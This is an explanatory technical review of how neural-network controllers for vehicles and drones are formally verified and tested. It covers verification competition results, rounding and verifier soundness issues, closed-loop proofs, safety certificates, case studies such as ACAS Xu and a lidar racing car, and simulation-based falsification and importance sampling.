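In the regular track, α,β-CROWN came first with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600. NeuralSAT scored 1,430.2, PyRAT 1,228.4, CORA 987.2, NNV 796.4, nnenum 740.3 and SobolBox 593.3. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the regular and extended sets.

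| Network | Parameters | Queries | Proofs | Counterexamples | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers (very small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
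| Vision transformers (very small photographs) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Road-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |

Across the regular track, α,β-CROWN left 124 of 2,699 queries unanswered, all of them about image classifiers. These figures don't apply to ordinary images, because the team that proposed the CIFAR-100 and vision-transformer queries removed those that a simple method could prove, and the time limit was only 100 seconds per query.

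The number of parameters in a network doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN resolved every query about it. Some of those queries allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most of the ReLU units fixed as active or inactive. The vision transformers also contain smooth functions that can't be split into a few linear cases.

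How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it is written, so two networks can behave identically on the road while only one is practical to verify. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided units. On a set of original and rewritten networks, the verifier α,β-CROWN answered 77.7% of the queries and the verifier PyRAT answered 35%.

The road-sign result is the most relevant to cars. The developers trained three networks with weights restricted to +1 or −1, which makes them suitable for small, low-power computers. Two of them recognised more than 95% of German road signs in an ordinary test, but the verifier found counterexamples for 43 of 45 queries and proved none. The queries cover only nine images, with changes of 1 to 15 brightness steps per pixel, so the result is not a failure rate for road signs.

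*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger contest, with 13 verifiers, 24 regular sets and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, which its developers produced in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second, PyRAT third and NeuralSAT fourth.

### Training a network that is easier to verify

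Engineers can train a network in a way that makes its behaviour easier to prove. Ordinary training lowers the error at each example, while certified training also lowers a calculated upper bound on the error over a small box of inputs around the example. The network learns to keep its decision constant throughout the box in a way that simple bounds can confirm.

Training networks in this way lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained like this for CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes. With a box of 2 brightness steps out of 255, one network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer was correct throughout the box. With a box of 8 steps, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the same images correctly. A passing shadow changes many pixels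 by more than 8 steps, so even the larger box does not cover it.

The proofs also take a lot of computing. The researchers gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries about six such networks, and it left 2,994 unanswered. The unanswered queries alone used about 35 days of computing time. A wider network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier proved robustness for only 60.3% of its images. It timed out on another 14.3%, so the true share of robust images could be as high as 74.6%.

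A manufacturer would have to weigh these figures against each other. A pedestrian detector with proofs for two-thirds of its images is probably a worse choice than one that has no proofs but makes a third as many mistakes. For a controller with five inputs, the loss of accuracy may be small, and the proof may cover every input it will receive.

### From single examples to whole ranges

Robustness proofs apply only to inputs inside the boxes they cover, and these boxes can be extremely small. One set of queries in the competition, MetaRoom, tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves slightly, in some cases by 0.01 millimetres, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a microsecond. α,β-CROWN answered 99 of the 100 queries in 2025, nearly all with proofs.

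Adjoining regions can cover a longer movement. A region that extends 0.01 millimetres in both directions is 0.02 millimetres wide, so 50,000 of them would cover one metre along a single axis, which a computer could manage. But a camera can move along three axes and rotate around each of them. With 50,000 steps for each of these six motions, a single scene would require about 10²⁸ regions.

One reply is to treat the proofs as part of a statistical test. If a verifier checks boxes around 10,000 randomly chosen images and succeeds for 66% of them, it will succeed for about 66% of new images from the same distribution. The estimate applies to images between the test examples, but only on average, and it has the same weaknesses as any held-out test.

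For networks with few inputs, engineers can instead verify the whole operating range. The safety certificates in the table are networks that divide a controller's possible states into safe and unsafe ones. The queries cover every state within fixed limits, with two to six numbers describing each state. α,β-CROWN answered all 12 queries. Half of the answers were counterexamples, so developers know which certificates they can't rely on.

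Some properties compare a network's outputs for two inputs. For example, engineers may want to prove that a higher speed never leads to a shorter following distance. They can state this property without specifying the right distance for each speed. To check it, a verifier needs two copies of the network, one for each speed. The 2026 competition introduced a new query format, VNN-LIB 2.0, which can express such comparisons directly.

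Camera images have too many pixels for this kind of verification, but generating the images with another network can reduce the number of inputs. In another set from the competition, a generator network draws small camera images of a vehicle ahead. Its five inputs are the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network and checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator.

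Three verifiers answered all 21 of these queries in 2025, with 9 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Each proof covers a whole range of distances and surroundings, which is much closer to what engineers need than a box around one image. But it covers only images that the generator can produce, so it may not apply to a trailer with a load hanging over the back if the generator never produces one. A counterexample may also result from an unrealistic image rather than a fault in the distance estimate.

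### Rounding and the code in the car

Mathematical proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after almost every step. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged. Subtracting 100,000,000 from that result gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Processors may add up a network's weighted sums in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two computers.

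Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another. They therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted a counterexample if it missed the forbidden outputs by no more than a millionth. With the tolerance, the verifiers' total number of wrong answers rose from 62 to 495. Most of the additional wrong answers came from SobolBox, an unsound verifier.

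Neither count is entirely reliable. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance changes the query, so a correct proof for the original query can conflict with a counterexample to the relaxed one. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to lie exactly within the input region, but its output could miss the forbidden set by up to 0.0001 and still earn the verifier points. The organisers could not use such a counterexample to penalise another verifier's proof.

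A car will rarely meet one of these borderline cases by chance, but an attacker can look for them. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to find images that fooled a network in regions that a complete verifier had classed as safe.

Engineers can deal with rounding by proving a slightly stronger property. Each 32-bit operation has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. In a sum of 1,000 products whose sizes add up to 10, the total error is at most about 0.0006. If a verifier proves that the correct class always leads by at least 0.01, errors of this size in the final layer can't change the decision. Errors from earlier layers can grow as they pass through the network, so the verifier has to include them in its bounds. It also has to round its own lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on an ordinary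 processor.

The software in the car may differ from the verified network in larger ways. To save memory and power, engineers often convert 32-bit weights to 8-bit whole numbers. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, the conversion can change each one by up to 0.004, about 65,000 times the rounding error of a 32-bit number. These changes could easily eliminate a margin of 0.01, so engineers should verify the converted network.

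According to Urban and Miné, the aviation software standard DO-178C allows a proof about source code to count as a proof about the compiled program only if the compilation is also certified. Aircraft developers can use CompCert, a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like the source code. A car's neural network may pass through a format converter, a compiler and a library for a special-purpose chip. Each needs its own evidence before a proof about the original network applies to the one in the car.

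### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are complicated programs and can contain bugs. SoundnessBench is a set of queries for finding these bugs, each built with a counterexample that common search methods are likely to miss. On the 50 queries of the 2025 edition, NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18. All 30 were false, because every query has a counterexample. The organisers' scoring accepted these false proofs as correct when it used no tolerance, and counted them as errors only when it used a small tolerance.

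α,β-CROWN found all 50 hidden counterexamples. Its own developers had proposed SoundnessBench, so this is weaker evidence of its quality than a result on somebody else's test would be. It also had no recorded errors in the rest of the regular track. But when nobody knows the right answer in advance, the organisers can detect a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample. A false proof on a hard query could easily go unnoticed.

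NNV's results on CIFAR-100 show how this can affect a ranking. With no tolerance, NNV got credit for 190 proofs on the 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN got credit for 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 queries must have had both a "proof" and a counterexample. With the small tolerance, the organisers counted exactly 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong. NNV's developers say they use a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees for larger networks, which may explain the conflict. An engineer who reads only that a tool "verified" a network could mistake such a result for a mathematical proof.

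A manufacturer can run two verifiers and accept a proof only if both agree. This helps less if the verifiers share code or methods. For instance, SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN use the same library to compute bounds, so an error in it could affect both.

A better solution is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. For the network that limits a command to 0.5, the proof has one part for each side of the split. On the right-hand side, h stands for the output of the second unit, and three facts are enough:

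- y = x − h
- h ≥ x − 0.5, because a ReLU output is never below its input
- y > 0.6, which is the forbidden output

The first two give y ≤ 0.5, which contradicts the third. On the left-hand side, y is zero, which also contradicts the third. The checker only has to confirm that the parts cover the whole region and that the arithmetic in each part is right, regardless of how the verifier chose the split or found the contradiction. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors of its own.

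Kaulen and colleagues name proofs of this kind as a long-term goal for the competition. Such a proof can become very large, because a verifier that splits a query into a million parts has to supply a contradiction for each one. The checker can divide these parts among many computers, since each can be checked separately.

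## Does a proof about the network make the vehicle safe?

Even a correct proof about a network usually covers one output at a time, whereas a crash results from a sequence of outputs. Suppose engineers prove that a network always commands full braking when a stationary obstacle is less than 20 metres ahead. A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 56 metres to stop. If it starts braking at 20 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 24 m/s, even though the network behaved exactly as proved. A network can also violate such a property harmlessly. If it steers slightly the wrong way for a twentieth of a second, the next command can correct the mistake.

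To prove that the vehicle is safe, engineers have to verify the closed loop, in which each command changes the vehicle's state and the new state determines the next command. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write one step of this loop as:

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + δ · (F(sₜ) + B·u(h(sₜ, ξₜ)) + εₜ)

The sensor h turns the state s and outside conditions ξ, such as lighting, into an observation. The network u turns the observation into a command. F describes how the state changes without a command, B describes how the command alters that change, and ε is any disturbance. Each step lasts δ seconds.

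In their emergency-braking example, the state consists of the distance d to a stationary obstacle and the speed v. Every 0.05 seconds, the controller chooses a braking command u between 0 and 1:

next d = d − 0.05v

next v = v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u)

The car slows at 2.53 m/s² without braking and at 7.93 m/s² with full braking. It is safe if it stops before the obstacle from every allowed starting state under every allowed condition.

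### Following every trajectory at once

A simulation follows one trajectory, but there are infinitely many starting states. Reachability analysis follows them all together:

1. The tool encloses the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. It calculates a range that contains every command the network can give for states in that shape, using the same bounding methods as for a single output.
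3. It puts the states and commands through the vehicle model and encloses the results in a new shape.
4. It checks whether the new shape overlaps the unsafe states. If not, it returns to step 2 and continues until the end of the chosen period.

If no shape overlaps the unsafe states, every trajectory is safe for that period. An overlap doesn't prove that the vehicle is unsafe, because the shape may include states that the vehicle can't reach. The procedure also works for a support vector machine, since step 2 needs only a range for the controller's output.

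The overestimates accumulate because each step starts from the previous enclosure. For example, let x be a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, and suppose each command moves the car by −0.5x. The true distance halves at every step, so a car that starts within 1 metre of the centre is within about a millimetre after ten steps. Interval arithmetic adds the range of x, −1 to 1, to the range of the movement, −0.5 to 0.5, and gives −1.5 to 1.5 after one step. This range is too wide because it includes impossible combinations, such as a movement of +0.5 when x is 1, where the movement is always −0.5. After ten steps, the range is −58 to 58 metres.

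Splitting the starting range into 100 slices reduces the final width from 115 metres to 1.15 metres per slice, but each slice still grows by half at every step. A better tool tracks how the command depends on x. If it can prove that the movement is always within 0.05 metres of −0.5x, then the next position is within 0.05 metres of 0.5x, and the range shrinks with each step towards −0.1 to 0.1 metres. Tools can also combine several steps into one calculation or work backwards from the unsafe states.

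### Certificates that avoid stepping through time

Engineers can avoid following trajectories if they find a safety certificate. One kind, a barrier function, assigns a number b to every state and meets three conditions:

- b is at most 0 in every starting state.
- b is above 0 in every unsafe state.
- If b is at most 0 in one state, it is also at most 0 in every possible next state.

The vehicle then never reaches an unsafe state, however long the trip lasts. For a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and can brake at 6 m/s², a natural choice is its stopping distance minus its distance from the obstacle:

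b = v²/12 − d

While the car brakes at 6 m/s², both terms fall at the same rate, so b stays constant. Harder braking lowers b. The third condition can therefore fail only if the car brakes too late. If commands are 0.05 seconds apart and the network never accelerates the car, it is enough for the network to command braking of at least 6 m/s² whenever d is below v²/12 + 0.05v, which is 34.3 metres at 20 m/s. An ordinary verifier can check this property of single outputs, and the barrier function extends the result to a proof about whole trajectories.

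A Lyapunov function proves that the vehicle settles at a target. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it falls at every step, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. In the lane example, x² works because it falls to a quarter of its value at each step. If the movement can be off by up to 0.05 metres, x² is certain to fall only when the car is more than 0.1 metres from the centre, so this proves that the car settles within about 0.1 metres of the centre.

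Certificates are hard to find for complicated vehicles, and failing to find one doesn't show whether the vehicle is safe. Engineers can train a second network to act as the certificate and then verify it, but half of the certificate queries in the 2025 verification competition ended in counterexamples. Verification is getting faster, though. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, the developers of α,β-CROWN say a new technique cut the time for checking Lyapunov networks by more than half.

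Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved that a car in a formal model of highway driving never collides, however long the trip. The proof allows for varying reaction times and braking forces but covers only a single lane with cars ahead or behind. When they applied their model to the neural controller's simulator, they found that the simulator did not match the written specification. After trying to correct the mismatches, they still found many counterexamples, which they take as a sign of faults in the training environment.

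### Collision avoidance in closed loop

The ACAS Xu networks for drones pass most of the standard queries about single outputs. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran checked whether the whole system keeps at least 500 feet between two aircraft flying at the same altitude. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors are perfect, the drone follows all advice exactly and immediately, and the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed.

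Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid and divided the possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they worked backwards in one-second steps to see whether its collisions could have started with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart. The program found collisions within a minute. When they replayed these collisions without the rounding, the aircraft still collided.

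In one encounter, the drone was already moving out of the path of an aircraft behind it when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180° to 180°. These values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

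The researchers could prove safety only under narrower conditions. One proof, which took 32 minutes, covers drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is close to the speed of sound and faster than most real drones fly. Another took about a minute but covers only a drone flying at 200 feet per second and another aircraft at 185. Both proofs apply only to the version with rounding and check the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would pass through the danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so they could collide between checks. However, the proofs cover every starting position, and such a collision would probably coincide with a check if the aircraft started slightly earlier or later.

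Bak and Tran also ran 150 million random simulations with the aircraft at the same altitude. They produced about 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters, so simulation alone would have shown that the system was unsafe. But none involved a drone faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. Another 150 million simulations with converging altitudes produced only about seven collisions.

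### A small racing car steered by lidar

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, compared a closed-loop proof with a real vehicle. They trained networks to steer a small racing car around a right-angled corner between two hallways at up to 2.4 m/s. In a full scan, the car's lidar measured the distance to the nearest surface along each of 1,081 laser rays, but most of the networks used only 21.

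The researchers wanted to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds from any starting point in a strip 20 cm wide. They divided the strip into slices of 0.5 cm or less. Verifying each slice took one to two and a half hours on average for the networks with 21 rays. The network accounted for about a tenth of that time, and most of it went into the car and the lidar, because a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls and the tool has to follow both possibilities. With 41 rays, the tool failed to finish 2 of 100 slices for one network, and it could not verify either network with 61 rays.

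The tool verified seven of the twelve controllers with 21 rays. The researchers then drove the real car ten times with each of the twelve, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
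| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

The seven verified controllers had some crashes, so the proofs did not apply fully to the real car. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving when the surfaces were covered, but the controllers without a proof did just as well. A controller may lack a proof only because the tool's ranges were too wide.

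The crashes resulted from faulty lidar readings. A ray that bounces off a shiny surface doesn't return, so the lidar reports open space where there is a wall. The proof assumed that this never happens. With the shiny surfaces uncovered, two verified controllers were safe in only 2 of 20 runs, while the other five were safe in 45 of 50. The tool had needed thinner slices to verify those two, so controllers that are harder to verify may cope less well with bad data. The evidence is weak because the researchers had trained those two with a different algorithm.

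### Replacing the camera with an image generator

A lidar model can use geometry to calculate the distance to a wall, but no formula gives the image that a camera will record. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses an image generator instead, similar to the one that draws a vehicle ahead in the verification competition. The paper's controller steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 m/s, using a camera on the wing. It estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

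The generator takes p, θ and two other numbers that represent other variation in the images, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of runway. The generator and controller combined have four inputs, while the controller alone takes 128 pixels. For each small cell of positions and headings, Katz and colleagues calculated the possible steering angles and the cells that the aircraft could reach next. They report that the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to the centre within a few seconds, for every image the generator can produce.

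The verified system used grey images of only 8 × 16 pixels, while the original images were in colour and had 200 × 360 pixels (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*). To check the generator, Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could produce. This tests whether the generator reproduces its training data, but not whether the data are complete. If no training image shows a wet runway, a generator that never produces one can still get a perfect score.

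Akinwande and colleagues applied the same idea to emergency braking, using 32 × 32 pixel images from a driving simulator. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With an existing generator of grey images, an earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. Their method decided all 10,000 in 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. Some of these failures may be unavoidable, because the modelled car needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s even under full braking.

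For colour images, the researchers built a new generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities with stated ranges, so engineers can list the conditions that a proof covers. They can't do this when the inputs are arbitrary random numbers. In 550 hours, the method proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided. The researchers used a simpler perception network than the original, with an average distance error of 0.38 metres instead of 0.17. The more accurate original was much harder to verify. In about ten hours, the method verified only 10 cells with it, compared with 120 with the simpler network.

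### The tools in 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of tools for verifying closed loops with neural controllers. This edition had four tools and 12 tasks. No controller had more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. By contrast, tools that verify single network outputs have proved properties of an image network with 138 million parameters.

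The task closest to ordinary driving is adaptive cruise control. A car travelling at about 30 m/s follows another car 79 to 100 metres ahead, which suddenly slows down. The tools have to prove that for five seconds the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. All four succeeded, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. However, the proof covers only those five seconds and does not cover an emergency stop. The car ahead slows at only about 2 m/s² and is still moving at about 23 m/s at the end.

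Other tasks remain difficult. In one, a controller has to bring a small four-rotor drone to a set height from anywhere within 0.4 metres of a starting point, with some variation in speed. CORA proved that it does in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove it only after its developers made each of the six starting ranges a hundred times narrower, which reduces the volume of starting states by a factor of 10¹². Neither of the tools tried on a spacecraft docking task could solve it in full. The spacecraft seemed stable in CORA's simulations, but the calculated set of states grew until it was useless.

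On a pendulum-balancing task, three tools proved that the controller meets its specification, while the fourth, immrax, showed that it doesn't. Both results can be right because the task updates the command every 0.05 seconds, but immrax can only model a controller that acts continuously. Sasaki and colleagues report that the tools solved essentially the same tasks as in 2025, although JuliaReach had become faster.

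### Testing the assumptions

A closed-loop proof applies to a real car only if its assumptions are true, and engineers can test each assumption with measurements.

Engineers can test the vehicle model by recording a few thousand manoeuvres, giving the model the same starting states and commands, and comparing its predictions with what the car did. They can then use the largest error as the limit on the disturbance ε and repeat the proof. With 3,000 independent manoeuvres, the 3/n rule implies with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of similar manoeuvres will exceed this limit. The recordings have to include bad conditions, such as a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s² and needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s.

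Engineers can check a lidar sensor model by placing the car at known positions and comparing the measured distances with the calculated ones. In the hallway, this would have revealed the missing rays. They can check an image generator by comparing real and generated images for the same position. Small differences in the pixels matter less than differences in the controller's response, so Akinwande and colleagues also compared the distances the perception network estimated from both kinds of image. Their "real" images came from a simulator, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator to a camera.

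The racing car's proof covers only starts within a strip 20 cm wide, and the cruise-control proof covers only starts with a gap of at least 79 metres. Engineers can record the car's state each time a driver switches the function on and count how often it falls outside the proven range. They can also program the car not to start the function in those cases.

**Other road users.** Recordings of traffic show how often a car ahead brakes harder than the proof assumes or another car cuts in. Engineers can then allow for harder braking, but the controller will have to keep a longer gap. Any proof must assume some limit on how other road users behave. Bak and Tran point out that no avoidance system can guarantee safety against a faster aircraft that manoeuvres to cause a collision. Similarly, a car stopped at a red light can't avoid a lorry behind it that fails to brake. Recordings may also underestimate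 how often cars cut in, because drivers may learn that an automated car always yields and begin to do it more.

### Are assumptions easier to check than a network?

The argument for closed-loop proofs is that they shift uncertainty from the network to assumptions that engineers can state and check. An engineer can measure whether a lidar ray returns from a glass door, but nobody can tell from thousands of weights whether a car will hit a wall. When the racing car crashed, Ivanov and colleagues could identify the false assumption, and they reproduced similar crashes in simulation by deleting five rays. Even knowing the cause, they couldn't train a controller that coped with the missing rays.

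A failed proof can be more useful than a successful one. Bak and Tran argue that a system should at least be safe under ideal conditions. The collisions they found occurred with perfect sensors and an aircraft that flew straight, so bad data or an erratic pilot can't have caused them. A proof of safety under the same conditions would have been much weaker evidence, because real sensors are imperfect and real pilots don't always fly straight.

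This case is convincing for a controller that receives a few measured quantities, such as two speeds and a gap, but much weaker for one that receives camera images. The proof then assumes that the generator can produce every relevant image the camera will record, including images of rare obstacles such as a sofa in the middle lane. Checking this assumption is about as hard as checking the original network, and engineers now have to validate two networks.

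In *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) consider it unrealistic to verify every part of an autonomous system and expect more from safeguards that operate while the system runs. When designing these safeguards, engineers can use a proof's assumptions to decide which quantities the car should monitor.

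## How do engineers search for failures before the vehicle is on the road?

Engineers who can't prove that a vehicle is safe in every situation can simulate many situations and look for one in which it fails. The simulator calculates what the sensors would measure, passes those readings to the vehicle's software, moves the vehicle as the software commands, and repeats the cycle until the scene ends. The engineers need only the software's outputs, so the same search works for a support vector machine, a neural network or a mixture of both. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) write in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that such "black-box" methods are often the only feasible option for large, complex systems.

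### From a traffic situation to a search problem

The German research project PEGASUS built a database of test scenarios at three levels of detail, which De Candido lists as functional, logical and concrete. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a slower car cuts in ahead on a motorway". A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a speed difference of 0 to 15 m/s. A concrete scenario sets exact values, such as a gap of 20 metres and a speed difference of 10 m/s, so that a simulator can run it.

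The engineers also need a pass criterion, for example that the gap never falls below 2 metres. Suppose the car under test takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² until it matches the other car's speed. The smallest gap is then:

smallest gap = d − 0.5v − v²/12

With d = 20 and v = 10, this is 6.7 metres and the car passes the test. With d = 15, it is 1.7 metres and the car fails, although the two cars never touch.

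Testing 100 values of d with 100 values of v takes only 10,000 runs. But the other car can do more than cut in once at a constant speed. In one simulation from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), each surrounding car can make any of 33 manoeuvres every tenth of a second. A single car then has about 10¹⁵² possible sequences in ten seconds, so engineers have to choose which ones to run.

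Engineers choose a search method based on what they want to find out. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers falsification and estimating failure probabilities. In falsification, engineers look for any sequence of disturbances that makes the vehicle violate its specification. A disturbance is anything the tester can vary, such as another car's braking or sensor noise. The failure probability is the chance that the vehicle violates its specification when disturbances occur as often as they do on the road. Corso and colleagues add a third task, finding the most likely failure.

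### The cost of random runs

The obvious way to estimate a failure probability p is to draw N scenarios at random, with realistic frequencies, and count the failures. The typical relative error is about:

1/√(pN)

Estimating a vehicle's failure rate from simulation with a standard error of 10% of that rate requires about 100 failures. If the vehicle fails once in a million runs, that means about 100 million runs. The estimate will still be off by more than 10% about one time in three, and reducing this to one time in twenty takes about 384 million runs. At ten seconds per run, 100 million runs would take one computer 32 years if it simulates in real time.

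Showing only that p is below one in a million takes fewer runs. By the 3/n rule, three million runs without a failure are enough. Hoeffding's inequality, a more general bound that Corso and colleagues mention, would require about 1.8 trillion. The 3/n rule needs far fewer because it uses the exact probability of a test without failures. But three million runs are still a lot to repeat after every change to the software.

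### Falsification

A random tester learns only whether each run passed. Falsification also uses a numerical safety margin, which is positive if the vehicle meets its specification and negative if it doesn't. In the cut-in example, the margin is the smallest gap minus 2 metres:

| Run | Gap d (m) | Speed difference v (m/s) | Smallest gap (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 | 25.4 | 23.4 |
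| 2 | 20 | 5 | 15.4 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 15 | 10 | 1.7 | −0.3 |

The first three runs pass, but the search program uses the falling margin to identify which changes make the situation more dangerous, and the fourth run fails.

A badly chosen margin can mislead the search. Corso and colleagues describe two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The usual margin is the larger of the two amounts by which their separations exceed these limits. If the aircraft are 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet vertically, the margin is 1,500, and a small change in altitude doesn't affect it, so it gives the search program no information that altitude matters. One remedy is to measure the two distances separately and let the program select which to reduce. Where no natural margin exists, engineers can train a model to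 provide one. Corso and colleagues mention neural networks and support vector machines for finding control systems that fail to settle.

A search can also get stuck where every small change makes the scene safer, even though a very different scene would cause a crash. Many programs therefore combine large random jumps with small improvements. Others build a tree of partial scenes. If the first eight seconds have brought the cars close together, the program saves that state and tries many versions of the last two seconds. This is faster, but the simulator must be able to restart from a saved state.

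Well-trained controllers that use cameras are particularly hard to falsify, because failures are rare and each run of a realistic simulator takes a lot of computing. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026) treats the vehicle and its controller as one larger system and plans a path for that system towards a failure, aiming to use as few simulator runs as possible.

### The most likely path to a failure

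Falsification often finds failures that hardly matter. For example, no driver could avoid a car that cuts in one metre ahead and stops dead. Engineers can exclude some of these cases by penalising scenarios in which road users break traffic laws, but this can also exclude realistic cases, because real drivers do break them.

Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee and colleagues developed for aircraft collision avoidance, searches for the most likely failure. A learning program chooses a disturbance at every step and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as a reward, plus a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward is the most likely one.

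Suppose the car ahead brakes gently in 10% of steps and hard in 0.1%, and otherwise keeps its speed. The vehicle under test crashes if the other car brakes hard twice in four steps or gently four times in a row. Two hard and two steady steps, in a given order, have a probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁷ and a total log-probability of −14.0. Four gentle steps have a probability of 10⁻⁴ and a total log-probability of −9.2. The program therefore ranks the second sequence higher. It is over a hundred times as likely, and probably more useful to fix.

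The most likely failure can be only a small part of the risk. If one failure has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and a thousand others have a probability of 10⁻⁷ each, those thousand together cause 99% of the failures. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) addresses this by training a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce a varied sample of likely failures.

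### Importance sampling

Engineers can use dangerous cases to estimate a failure probability if they correct for having chosen them. In importance sampling, they draw scenarios from a distribution q that contains more dangerous cases than the real distribution p, and give each failure a weight:

estimated failure probability = (1/N) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · F(xᵢ)

Here F(xᵢ) is 1 if the vehicle fails in scenario xᵢ and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in one drive in 100,000, and the vehicle crashes in 10% of those drives, so the true crash rate is one in a million. The engineers simulate 2,000 drives and include a dangerous cut-in in half of them. They get about 100 crashes, each with a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The estimate is 100 × 0.00002/2,000, or one in a million, with a typical error of about 10%. Random sampling would have needed 100 million runs to get the same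 error.

However, the estimate can be badly wrong if q gives too little probability to a type of failure. Suppose q misses a second type of crash, which also happens once in a million ordinary drives, so the true rate is two in a million. The 1,000 ordinary drives in the test have only a 0.1% chance of including such a crash. In the other 99.9% of tests, the engineers report half the true rate and have no sign of the error in their data. In the rare test that does include the crash, its weight is about 2 and the estimate rises to about one in a thousand. The formula is correct on average over many tests, but the engineers run only one. Corso and colleagues recommend checking for large weights, which doesn't help if the failure never occurs in the test.

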